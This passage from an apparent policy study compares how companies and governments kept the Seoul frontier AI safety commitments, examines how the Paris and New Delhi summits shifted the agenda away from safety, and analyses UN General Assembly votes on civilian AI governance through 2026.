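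No company from a middle power has joined since the launch. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed just before the Paris summit, and METR's list from December 2025 shows no other additions. The Korean government helped negotiate the promise to set risk thresholds, but the three companies it was still relying on for a leading national model in January 2026 had not made that promise. LG and SK Telecom had signed only the softer business pledge in Seoul, and Upstage appears on neither list. Naver, the only contestant that had promised to set thresholds, was no longer in the competition.

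### How the American signatories compare

American companies were more likely to publish a framework. Of the nine that signed in May 2024, seven had one on METR's list by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Inflection had published nothing. Nvidia and Magic, which signed later, both had frameworks. Among the six original signatories from middle powers, only Cohere, G42 and Naver had one, and none of the Chinese signatories did.

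The comparison makes the American companies look a little better than they should, because some of them already had safety frameworks when they signed. METR's *Published company policies* dates Anthropic's first framework to September 2023, before even the Bletchley summit. The Seoul text therefore mostly described something Anthropic already had, while Naver and G42 still had to write their frameworks.

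The leading American frameworks are also more specific than Naver's or Samsung's. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has separate capability levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, as well as a section on models whose aims conflict with those of their developers. But even the better frameworks fall well short of what the industry could do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by the risk-management group SaferAI, scored all twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria. The median score was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 54 per cent.

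SaferAI's scores are less useful for judging G42 because SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, according to *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos 2025), a talk by SaferAI's founder. METR also advised G42. Their help probably explains why the framework follows the Seoul structure so closely, and it suggests that outside advice is an easy way for a company with little experience to comply.

In 2026 several American companies began to retreat from the most demanding part of the promise. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. This conflicts with clause IV, under which a company stops when it can't control the risk, whether or not its rivals do.

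Anthropic and OpenAI have also endorsed the option of a wider pause, provided that leading developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time and can verify that the others have stopped. This condition is a reasonable response to competition, but companies can't organise such a pause by themselves. Governments would need to negotiate it, and a trusted body would need to check that developers comply.

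Outsiders also dispute whether the companies follow the rules they have kept. Google promises to run new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 it released a new version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, and a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro. Both positions have some merit, and no independent body can settle such a dispute before a release.

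The American companies mostly published frameworks and then loosened them, whereas TII and Mistral never published any. Outsiders can more easily criticise the American companies in detail because they can compare the companies' conduct with their frameworks.

### The thresholds governments promised

Britain's press release made the ministers' plan sound firmer than it was. It said countries had agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds", but the ministers had stated only an ambition to develop proposals for consideration before the Paris summit.

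Governments do not appear to have met even the weaker target. A month after Paris, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published policies on severe risks, each for its own models. Some laws, such as California's, use numerical thresholds, but these mostly determine which developers have to follow the rules, and they don't establish when a model is too dangerous to release.

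The companies had agreed to define their thresholds with input from their home governments, "as appropriate", and in line with international agreements, while the governments planned to define theirs with help from the companies. Part of the problem was that neither had to go first, and the company frameworks ended up with different thresholds or none.

An AI middle power could have taken on this task, because defining how much AI help with a biological weapon is dangerous requires scientists and test results but not a frontier developer. Korea could have circulated a draft as the outgoing host, and France could have treated agreement on a threshold as a requirement for a successful summit. If either tried, it doesn't seem to have produced a shared threshold.

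### Did companies below the frontier have anything to report?

Mistral, TII and Samsung can defend themselves by pointing to the wording of the commitments. The eight clauses apply only to frontier AI, defined as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". No company from Korea, France or the UAE had such a model, so on a strict reading the clauses did not yet apply to these three.

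That defence fits badly with how some of the companies described themselves. In August 2024, Naver (2024) called its HyperCLOVA X "a frontier AI model" and only the third model of its scale in the world. Naver did publish a safety framework, but a company that advertises a frontier model can hardly deny being a frontier developer when asked to publish such a framework.

An honest framework also would not have been much of a burden. A company could have explained in a few pages why its models were below the frontier, how it would notice if that changed, and what it would do then. Signatories had already agreed in Clause II to monitor how close their models were to a threshold. METR offers an example written for companies in this position, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*.

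The definition is a more serious problem because it compares a model with its competitors, whereas the danger depends on what the model can do. Suppose a French model in 2026 could help an amateur build a weapon, but American models were more capable. The French model would fall outside the commitments, even though it would have counted as frontier AI in 2024 and would be just as dangerous in 2026. A company that stayed a year behind the leaders could keep releasing more powerful models without the commitments ever applying to it.

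The defence is stronger for testing. Trials of whether a model helps people make biological weapons are expensive and need rare expertise, so a small developer may reasonably wait for some sign that its model is capable enough to provide such help. Mistral's lack of published results is therefore poor evidence that its models are dangerous.

If the commitments didn't apply to these companies in 2024, signing required almost nothing of them, yet it put them on a short list with OpenAI and Google, in front of the world's press. Their governments could point to that list as well. The first real requirement was a document due nine months later, and a company that failed to write it stayed on the list. The UK government last updated its page on the commitments on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, to add the four new signatories. It has not used the page to record which companies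 met the commitments.

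## Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026: how two hosts changed the agenda

The next summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, the deadline for the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. None presented a framework at the official event, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. They showed off new products there instead. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, recalls in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that people who wanted to discuss the frameworks met in hotels around the city.

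The host of a summit chooses its name, its speakers and most of its subjects. France used this to shift attention from safety to investment and access. India, which co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the next one in New Delhi in February 2026, went further. Many safety researchers concluded that the hosts had weakened the focus on safety to promote themselves. A more generous view is that they opened the talks to countries that earlier summits had left out, and kept the United States and China involved when both would have rejected a narrow text on catastrophic risks and left.

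### Paris turns from safety to "action"

France had settled on its theme by May 2024, when leaders called the next meeting the "AI Action Summit" in the Seoul Declaration (reproduced by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources). Donald Trump won the American presidential election more than five months later, so his dislike of safety rules can't explain the new name, although it may have affected the summit's final text.

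The meeting was also far bigger than its predecessors. Britain had limited Bletchley to 100 people from about 30 countries, while France brought in more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. The programme covered investment, culture, jobs, the environment and access to AI for poorer countries. A working group on governance had spent seven months preparing for the meeting. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the group's Indian and French chairs, Singh and Verdier, puts its membership at 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups.

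The summit's final text is the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full. The signatories set six priorities, beginning with wider access to AI. They announced a platform to support AI projects in the public interest and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, and they welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use.

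The signatories of the Paris statement dealt with safety in one short paragraph. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the companies' commitments and promised to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", which mostly means false or manipulated content. They named no other risks, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. They also left out risk thresholds, although ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals for these ready before Paris.

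The wording barely changed at the summit. The safety paragraph is the same in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a draft that EU officials circulated three days before the opening. One sentence on governance did change. In the draft, participants claimed to have "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", which had been the working group's main task. In the final version, they only took note of discussions in other forums.

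Paris did produce a safety measure outside the summit statement. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, used the summit to introduce a reporting framework for developers that follow the Hiroshima code of conduct. Participating companies disclose how they manage risks, and outsiders can compare their answers. France hosted the launch, but the framework came from a G7 process that Japan had started.

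### Who signed in Paris, and who refused

Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed the statement. The countries included Japan, Korea, the UAE and India. China also signed, though it had not signed the ministers' text in Seoul.

The United States and Britain both refused to sign. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which had joined the Seoul ministers, are also missing from the list of signatories. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that several countries from the Bletchley process refused to sign, but the list doesn't show whether an absent government objected or just didn't get around to signing.

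"I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," the American vice president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit, according to the Washington Examiner's *JD Vance praises AI as 'most promising' technology seen 'in generations'*. But the summit's statement contained very little about safety, and CSIS reports that the Americans disliked its emphasis on multilateral bodies, inclusion, diversity and the environment.

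Ó hÉigeartaigh also cites a report in The Times that the United States had insisted that the final text leave out existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster), AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. The text refers several times to the UN and the environment but never to existential risk. France therefore met at most one of the three reported demands, and it may not have seen that one as a concession. According to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for Macron, dismissed existential risk as "science fiction".

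Britain gave the opposite reason for refusing. A government spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on the "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied it was following Washington, and Britain did sign other texts at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the statement. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it would preserve opportunities to work closely with American partners.

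### Selling France

Macron gave his main speech to investors and entrepreneurs on the first evening. He announced €109 billion of French and foreign private investment over an unspecified number of years (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). He compared it with recent American announcements and found it "at the right scale" for a country of France's size. "We are back in the race now," he said of data centres. He asked his audience to choose France and Europe for AI, and added that "this is exactly what this summit is about".

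Most of Macron's speech was a sales pitch. France had identified 35 sites for data centres and had exported 90 terawatt-hours of electricity the year before. More than three-quarters of its power was nuclear, so investors could have low-carbon electricity without waiting. Macron changed Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill" to "plug, baby, plug", and promised to approve projects as quickly as France had rebuilt Notre-Dame. He also announced that Peugeot and Citroën had reached an agreement with Mistral, and urged European companies to buy European.

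Sustainability was therefore both a cause France supported and a way to advertise itself. The statement's support for open AI models and its warning against market concentration served both purposes too. Many governments could endorse these positions in good faith, but they also suit Mistral, which releases open models and competes with much larger American companies.

Macron did tell the investors that he and other leaders would discuss regulation the next day. When they did, he defended it, and the BBC quotes him as saying, "We need these rules for AI to move forward." DW reports that he also called for less red tape in his closing address. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen struck a similar balance. She announced €50 billion to add to the €150 billion that companies and investors had pledged for European AI.

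### New Delhi's voluntary declaration

India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the series held in the Global South, a loose term for developing countries. About 300,000 people attended, and Brookings describes the event as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's electronics ministry, said India deliberately made the summit open so that ordinary people could hear the leading thinkers on AI.

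India organised the programme into seven "chakras", or pillars: skills, social empowerment, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. The final declaration has a section on each. In the section on access, governments took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is meant to help all countries obtain basic AI resources. Other sections cover a collection of successful AI projects that countries can copy, a network of scientific institutions, and guidance on retraining workers.

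All of these initiatives are optional. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, uses the word "voluntary" ten times. It doesn't contain the words "risk" or "safety" or refer to the earlier summits. Its closest equivalent to a safety measure is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of tools, benchmarks and advice. The library could help a small government that wants to test models and has no institute of its own, but it places no duty on developers.

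The United States, China and Britain all endorsed the declaration. The embassy lists 87 countries, plus the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations. The embassy's list includes Russia and Ukraine, as well as Iran and Israel. Securing all these endorsements was a diplomatic achievement of a kind, but governments in open conflict with each other are unlikely to have agreed to anything very demanding.

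Diplomats had largely settled the wording before the summit. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, is almost identical to the final version and already has all ten uses of "voluntary". It is not publicly known who asked for them.

The changes to the agenda suited the United States. Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science policy, told the other delegations in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He welcomed the move from "safety" to "action" to "impact" in the summits' titles, but suspected that it was mostly cosmetic. He also told governments that they did not need to join "purely symbolic" international efforts, although his own government endorsed a non-binding declaration at the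 same summit. Brookings takes the endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation even while it opposes binding rules.

Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with its position a year earlier. The Indian text has even less on national security than the French one, and nothing on how global governance should work. Perhaps British officials saw no harm in a text that didn't attempt global governance, whereas the Paris signatories had endorsed a UN process. But the most obvious difference was that the United States also signed this time, so it is reasonable to suspect alliance pressure, despite what Downing Street said about Paris.

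### What companies and investors promised in New Delhi

Companies made two voluntary promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Canada's Cohere among the participants, as well as four Indian developers: Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. No Indian company had signed the Seoul commitments, so India brought new developers into the process.

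The first promise is that companies will provide anonymised, aggregated information on how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs, skills and productivity (IANS, *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*). The second is that they will improve how they test AI systems in different languages and cultures. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call this the first commitment of its kind and credit years of research and advocacy for it.

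Testing in more languages could make models safer, because a model that refuses to help with a weapon when asked in English might comply when asked in Tamil. But companies can also keep the promise just by checking that a model writes good Tamil. Unlike in Seoul, they did not agree to set a danger threshold or to withhold a model that crossed it.

The electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the initiative put India "at the forefront of building a Global South-led perspective on AI governance", according to DT Next. He presented inclusion as a field India could lead, which is close to what Larson and Shevchenko call creativity.

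The Indian government also announced investment. The headline of *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) refers to a "$200 billion boost", while Vaishnaw claimed more than $250 billion for infrastructure alone, according to NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration*. The higher figure is about 200 times the five-year budget of the government's own AI programme, so nearly all of it must come from companies. Like Macron's €109 billion, it is a total of investors' pledges.

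### The wording side by side

These short passages show how governments' language on the same subjects changed from one summit to the next.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Models that might "evade human oversight", or help make chemical or biological weapons | "the risks of AI to information integrity" | "the potential security aspects" |
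| Developers | "the particular responsibility of developers for the safety of these systems" | "we note the voluntary commitments launched there" | "industry-led voluntary measures" |
| Testing | "credible external evaluations for frontier AI models" | "continue the work on AI transparency" | "tools, benchmarks and best practices that all can access" |
| Access | "the benefits of AI should be shared equitably" | "assist developing countries in artificial intelligence capacity-building" | "enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources" |
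| International governance | "strengthen international cooperation" | "initiate a Global Dialogue on AI governance" | "while respecting national sovereignty" |

The Seoul ministers described specific things a model might do, whereas governments in New Delhi agreed only that understanding security better was important. Most of that change took place in Paris, so when India drafted its declaration, it had little left to remove on severe risks except the favourable mentions of Bletchley and Seoul.

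Governments devoted much more text to access, but the wording committed them to little. In Seoul, ministers were "committed to" helping to close the gaps between countries through education and training. In New Delhi, governments "recognize the importance" of affordable AI resources and "take note" of the charter meant to provide them. India did not get other governments to promise chips or money, even though access was the subject it cared about most.

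### The case that the hosts diluted safety

The evidence that France's commercial ambitions shaped the summit is fairly strong. France chose a new theme before the American election, its president said the summit was about getting investors to choose France, and the statement promoted several things that French companies sell. Transformer reports that participants sat through endless promotion of Mistral and other French start-ups. Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* reports that Rob Reich, a Stanford scholar who took part in events around the summit, saw a major shift from risk towards opportunity and national self-interest.

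France also gave safety little space at the summit. The first full *International AI Safety Report*, which more than a hundred people helped produce, came out just before the summit but was discussed in a back room. France could have given the report an hour on the main stage and still kept a broad agenda.

Researchers reacted angrily. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, called the failure to address catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Yoshua Bengio, who led the report, said the summit had missed an opportunity to take major risks more seriously, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called it a missed opportunity. The Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign.

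Most of these critics had long wanted governments to put catastrophic risk first, so almost any broad agenda would have disappointed them. Rebecca Finlay, who leads the Partnership on AI, was more positive. She thought the right people were having the right conversations, even if the official results showed little progress. The voluntary Bletchley and Seoul texts also still stood, because nobody in Paris withdrew them.

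The same charge is weaker against India. Its ministers had long argued that safety includes fair access to compute and data, so the New Delhi programme matched a view they already held. India also left more room for safety than its declaration suggests. Bengio presented the second *International AI Safety Report* at the summit. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) covers a session in which ministers from Singapore and Malaysia discussed testing and enforcement with the head of the OECD, who favoured a common system for reporting AI incidents. At the same session, Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, called for a slowdown in the race to superintelligence. But governments had adopted their declaration the day before, on 19 February, so the session could not have influenced the text.

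Neither host's behaviour proves that it was seeking status. Macron's talk of the race and his comparison with the United States suggest that rank mattered to him, but a president with no interest in rank would also have wanted €109 billion of investment and would probably have given a similar speech about nuclear power.

### The case that they kept more countries in the room

Both hosts widened participation. Twenty-seven countries joined the ministers' statement in Seoul, 58 signed in Paris and at least 87 signed in New Delhi. Three of the Seoul countries were African, compared with seven in Paris and twelve on the Indian embassy's list of New Delhi signatories. People in these countries will live with the effects of frontier models, but their governments had almost no say in the earlier texts.

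Both hosts gave inclusion as a reason for their choices. Macron said that France had asked India to co-chair because both countries believed in AI that serves humanity, and that he wanted to work with both the United States and China "whatever the geopolitics will be". Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, told NBC News (*India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*) that it was good for the world not to see AI only as a race between the United States and China. He thought India was the country rejecting that idea most confidently.

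But wider participation didn't necessarily give poorer countries more influence or resources. David Leslie, an AI ethics researcher quoted by Euronews (2025), complained that Paris had done too little about unequal access to computing and digital infrastructure. A year later, much of the practical help offered in New Delhi came from the United States, with conditions that suited American companies. Kratsios announced new programmes at several American agencies, as well as a World Bank fund, to help developing countries pay for AI and import American technology.

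The claim that a broader agenda kept the superpowers involved is more difficult to judge. The four summits give a mixed picture.

| Text | Severe risks | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Catastrophic harm | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Weapons and loss of control | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris, 2025 | Not named | Refused | Signed | Refused |
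| New Delhi, 2026 | Not named | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The United States and China both signed a text on catastrophic harm in 2023, so the subject alone does not keep them from signing. France left severe risks out in 2025, but the United States still did not sign, apparently because of the themes France had added. Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore argues for narrow talks on the most advanced models. He thinks they would threaten Washington less than a broad agenda because they would not require regulation across the whole economy. He still commends France for bringing the Americans and the Chinese to the summit.

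The American government changed between Seoul and Paris, which complicates the comparison. Joe Biden's administration signed the Bletchley declaration, but Donald Trump's might have refused the same words. If the report in The Times is right, Trump's administration would have refused any mention of existential risk. It might have been more willing to discuss terrorists using AI to build a biological weapon, a more familiar security problem. None of the four summits offered Trump's officials a text limited to such dangers.

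The United States signed in New Delhi after refusing in Paris, which India can present as a success for its role as a broker. But the United States didn't change its mind about the Paris statement. The New Delhi text left out the commitment to a UN dialogue on governance and included so little about safety that it barely counts as a safety agreement. Chatham House warns of this problem in UN talks, where seeking consensus can reduce a text to what the least willing government will accept.

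The two published drafts cannot show who wanted severe risks left out, because both were written after most of the bargaining was over. If an earlier French draft included a paragraph on biological weapons or loss of control and the Americans insisted on removing it, France would deserve much less of the blame. If no draft ever had such a paragraph, France probably made the decision. Officials from 29 countries took part in the governance working group, which met for seven months before the summit, so they may well know what happened.

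## Votes at the United Nations on civilian AI

A government can sign a summit declaration without revealing what it argued for. The UN General Assembly can be more informative, because any member can request a recorded vote, which makes the others take a side. Of the Assembly's five main decisions on civilian AI since March 2024, three passed without a vote and two, both in 2026, went to a recorded vote.

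### How the Assembly decides

A government that wants a General Assembly resolution drafts a text, negotiates it with other delegations and asks other states to put their names to it as sponsors. Many drafts go first to one of the Assembly's six main committees, where every member state has a seat. The Second Committee, for example, deals with economics and finance. Committees recommend drafts to the plenary, the meeting of the whole Assembly, which adopts or rejects them. Most drafts pass if more states vote for them than against, not counting abstentions.

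Resolutions don't bind states, so their authority comes mostly from the number of governments that support them. Sponsors therefore often soften a text to avoid a vote. A state that still dislikes the text loses little by letting it pass, but might end up in a tiny minority if it asks for a vote.

When there is a roll call, delegations other than the draft's sponsors can also explain their votes in short speeches. These explanations are often more useful than the votes, because two states may vote the same way for different reasons.

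### An American text and a Chinese one

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), on 21 March 2024. The United States led the drafting, and the text promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that would also help poorer countries develop (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). The original sponsors included Korea, Japan, France, the UAE, Brazil and Singapore. India, Saudi Arabia and China added their names later. India had publicly backed the text a week before its adoption, in the EEAS's *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024).

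On 1 July 2024 the Assembly adopted, again without a vote, a resolution proposed by China on capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI. Fortune (2024) counted more than 140 sponsors. The Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its "positive role" but attacked a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI.

Korea, Japan, France, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Singapore sponsored both texts, as did the United States and China. A middle power could please the two rivals by sponsoring both, and neither text restricted its companies.

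India did not sponsor the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), although the subject was close to its own argument about fair access to compute. Rivalry with China is the obvious explanation, but India's absence is weak evidence of it, because Mexico and Argentina didn't sponsor the text either and India did not ask for a vote. If rivalry was the reason, India may have disliked helping China lead a cause it wanted to lead itself, or it may have had security in mind.

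### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for civilian AI. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out what each may do.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They write one report a year summarizing existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but can't tell governments how to respond.

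The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Its seven themes include safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, open-source models and gaps in countries' capacity. The themes don't mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations, and no delegation asked for a vote on the result. Speaking for the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, Iraq said the group had shown "considerable flexibility", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, called the consensus a sign that the UN was still relevant.

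The United States broke with that consensus six months later, on 12 February 2026, when the Assembly met to appoint the 40 experts whom the Secretary-General had recommended. The United States asked for a recorded vote. Its representative registered a "strong objection" to the panel as constituted and called both the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

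Ukraine's vote was almost entirely a response to the expert nominated by Russia, who Ukraine's representative said managed a leading state-owned bank. He supported the panel itself, but because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not reject one name without withholding support from the other 39. Korea, Canada, Switzerland, Norway and Ukraine had all joined an EU statement welcoming the panel. Ukraine's case shows that joining the statement does not prove that a state voted for the panel.

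The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote. Korea, Japan, France, the UAE and India neither opposed the panel nor abstained, so each either voted for it or did not vote. The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, probably including Korea, Japan and France. All five countries had a small stake in the outcome because the appointees included experts from each. IISD, a research institute, lists those from France, Japan, Korea and the UAE, and UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel* describes the Indian appointee.

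El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue, which took place in Geneva in July 2026 alongside an AI conference run by the UN's telecommunications agency. Under the 2025 resolution, the co-chairs of each Dialogue write a summary of the discussions. Governments do not have to approve it line by line, so it is weak evidence of what any one of them would accept. It also leaves the meeting's conclusions open to dispute, and disputes over them began within months.

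### The Russian draft of November 2026

In November 2026 Russia asked the Second Committee to approve a resolution on the first year of the panel and the Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The draft affirmed the UN's central role in coordinating discussions of AI and called for technology transfer, stronger "digital sovereignty" and help for developing countries. It did not cover military uses.

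In RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, says other delegations accused Russia of setting up parallel negotiations, quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary and giving too much attention to open-source technology. He says his delegation removed the most contentious passages in response. The draft still went to a vote, and the committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions.

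Some reports put the abstentions at 42, a figure from Russian outlets that relied on Chumakov. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47, citing a UN press release. The higher figure also fits better with turnout at the same meeting, where 184 states took part in a vote on trade and 183 in one on dust storms. The total for the AI vote is 183 states with 47 abstentions, but only 178 with 42. On either count, more states abstained or voted against the draft than voted for it.

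The opponents gave different reasons. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, objected mainly on procedural grounds. Japan, Switzerland, Norway and Paraguay also voted against.

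Mexico voted in favour, but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because developing countries had no secure funding to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue. Chumakov gave a simpler explanation for the split, telling the Russian state outlet Sputnik that the draft's supporters did not want "a handful of states and corporations" to dictate their digital future (*Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative*, 2026).

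The table compares the positions of thirteen states. Early sponsors backed the draft when it first appeared, and later sponsors joined before adoption. None of the thirteen opposed the panel's members or abstained, so the February column shows how each state responded in the debate.

| State | American text, March 2024 | Chinese text, July 2024 | Panel members, February 2026 | Russian draft, November 2026 |
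|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | Early sponsor | Later sponsor | Welcomed, with the EU | Vote not reported |
| Japan | Early sponsor | Later sponsor | No statement reported | Against |
| France | Early sponsor | Later sponsor | Welcomed, as an EU member | Opposed, through the EU |
| UAE | Early sponsor | Later sponsor | Welcomed, through the Group of 77 | Vote not reported |
| India | Later sponsor | Not a sponsor | Welcomed, through the Group of 77 | Vote not reported |
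| Saudi Arabia | Later sponsor | Later sponsor | Welcomed, through the Group of 77 | Vote not reported |
| Brazil | Early sponsor | Later sponsor | Welcomed, through the Group of 77 | Vote not reported |
| Singapore | Early sponsor | Later sponsor | Welcomed, through the Group of 77 | Vote not reported |
| Canada | Early sponsor | Later sponsor | Welcomed, with the EU | Against |
| Switzerland | Later sponsor | Later sponsor | Welcomed, with the EU | Against |
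| Norway | Later sponsor | Later sponsor | Welcomed, with the EU | Against |
| Britain | Early sponsor | Later sponsor | Spoke separately | Criticised the draft; vote not reported |
| Mexico | Not a sponsor | Not a sponsor | Welcomed | For |

It would be risky to infer the missing November votes from how the states' usual allies voted. The UAE, India, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Singapore all belong to the Group of 77, but the draft received only 79 votes in favour, so more than 50 of the group's members cannot have supported it. If all 27 EU members, the United States and Britain voted no, they and the seven other opponents named in the press total 36, leaving 21 opponents unidentified. Korea could easily be one of them, but it could also have abstained.

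The committee's vote is not final. The plenary is due to consider the draft in December 2026, and states may vote differently there.

### What the votes measure

None of these texts would stop a company from training or releasing a model, so in the earlier calculation of when a state signs, the chance that the limit binds its own developers (q) is close to zero. A state could vote for all of them and still refuse a cap on frontier models, or vote against the Russian draft and accept a strict cap. The votes are mostly evidence of states' views on who should run the discussion of AI and who should get access to it.

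Who sponsored a text clearly mattered. Japan, Canada, Switzerland and Norway all sponsored China's text on capacity-building in 2024, then opposed a Russian draft on much the same subject in 2026. Objections to helping poorer countries with AI can't easily explain that. But several things had changed at once. Russia was at war with Ukraine and had North Korea as a co-sponsor, the United States had moved from sponsoring to opposing, and the draft added disputed points about the UN's role. The roll call doesn't show how much each of these mattered.

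A less controversial resolution, on digital technology for development, met far less opposition. When the Second Committee voted on it in November 2025, only Argentina and the United States voted against it and Israel abstained, according to a UN General Assembly record. Britain and the UAE voted in favour. Micronesia, Nepal and Serbia later said they had meant to vote for it, so a state's absence from the roll call may be accidental.

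Procedural questions could also split states with similar views. In November 2026, Mexico and Canada were both concerned about how the draft treated existing arrangements, yet Mexico voted for it and Canada against. Demands for access to AI didn't determine votes either. In February, the Group of 77 (2026) had asked for affordable financing, technology transfer and a full role in shaping the rules. Zambia shared the concern about having a role, but abstained on a draft that Russia presented as help for developing countries.

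Votes have also become more common, so the fact that a text goes to a vote is less informative than it was. In 2024 the Assembly adopted 39 resolutions from the Second Committee and voted on eight of them, according to the United Nations. At the meeting in November 2026 that approved the Russian draft, the committee voted on twelve of thirteen texts. A day earlier, it had voted on nine of twelve, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026). The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2026) even lists a recorded vote on International Coffee Day, which passed by 150 to 1 with one abstention.

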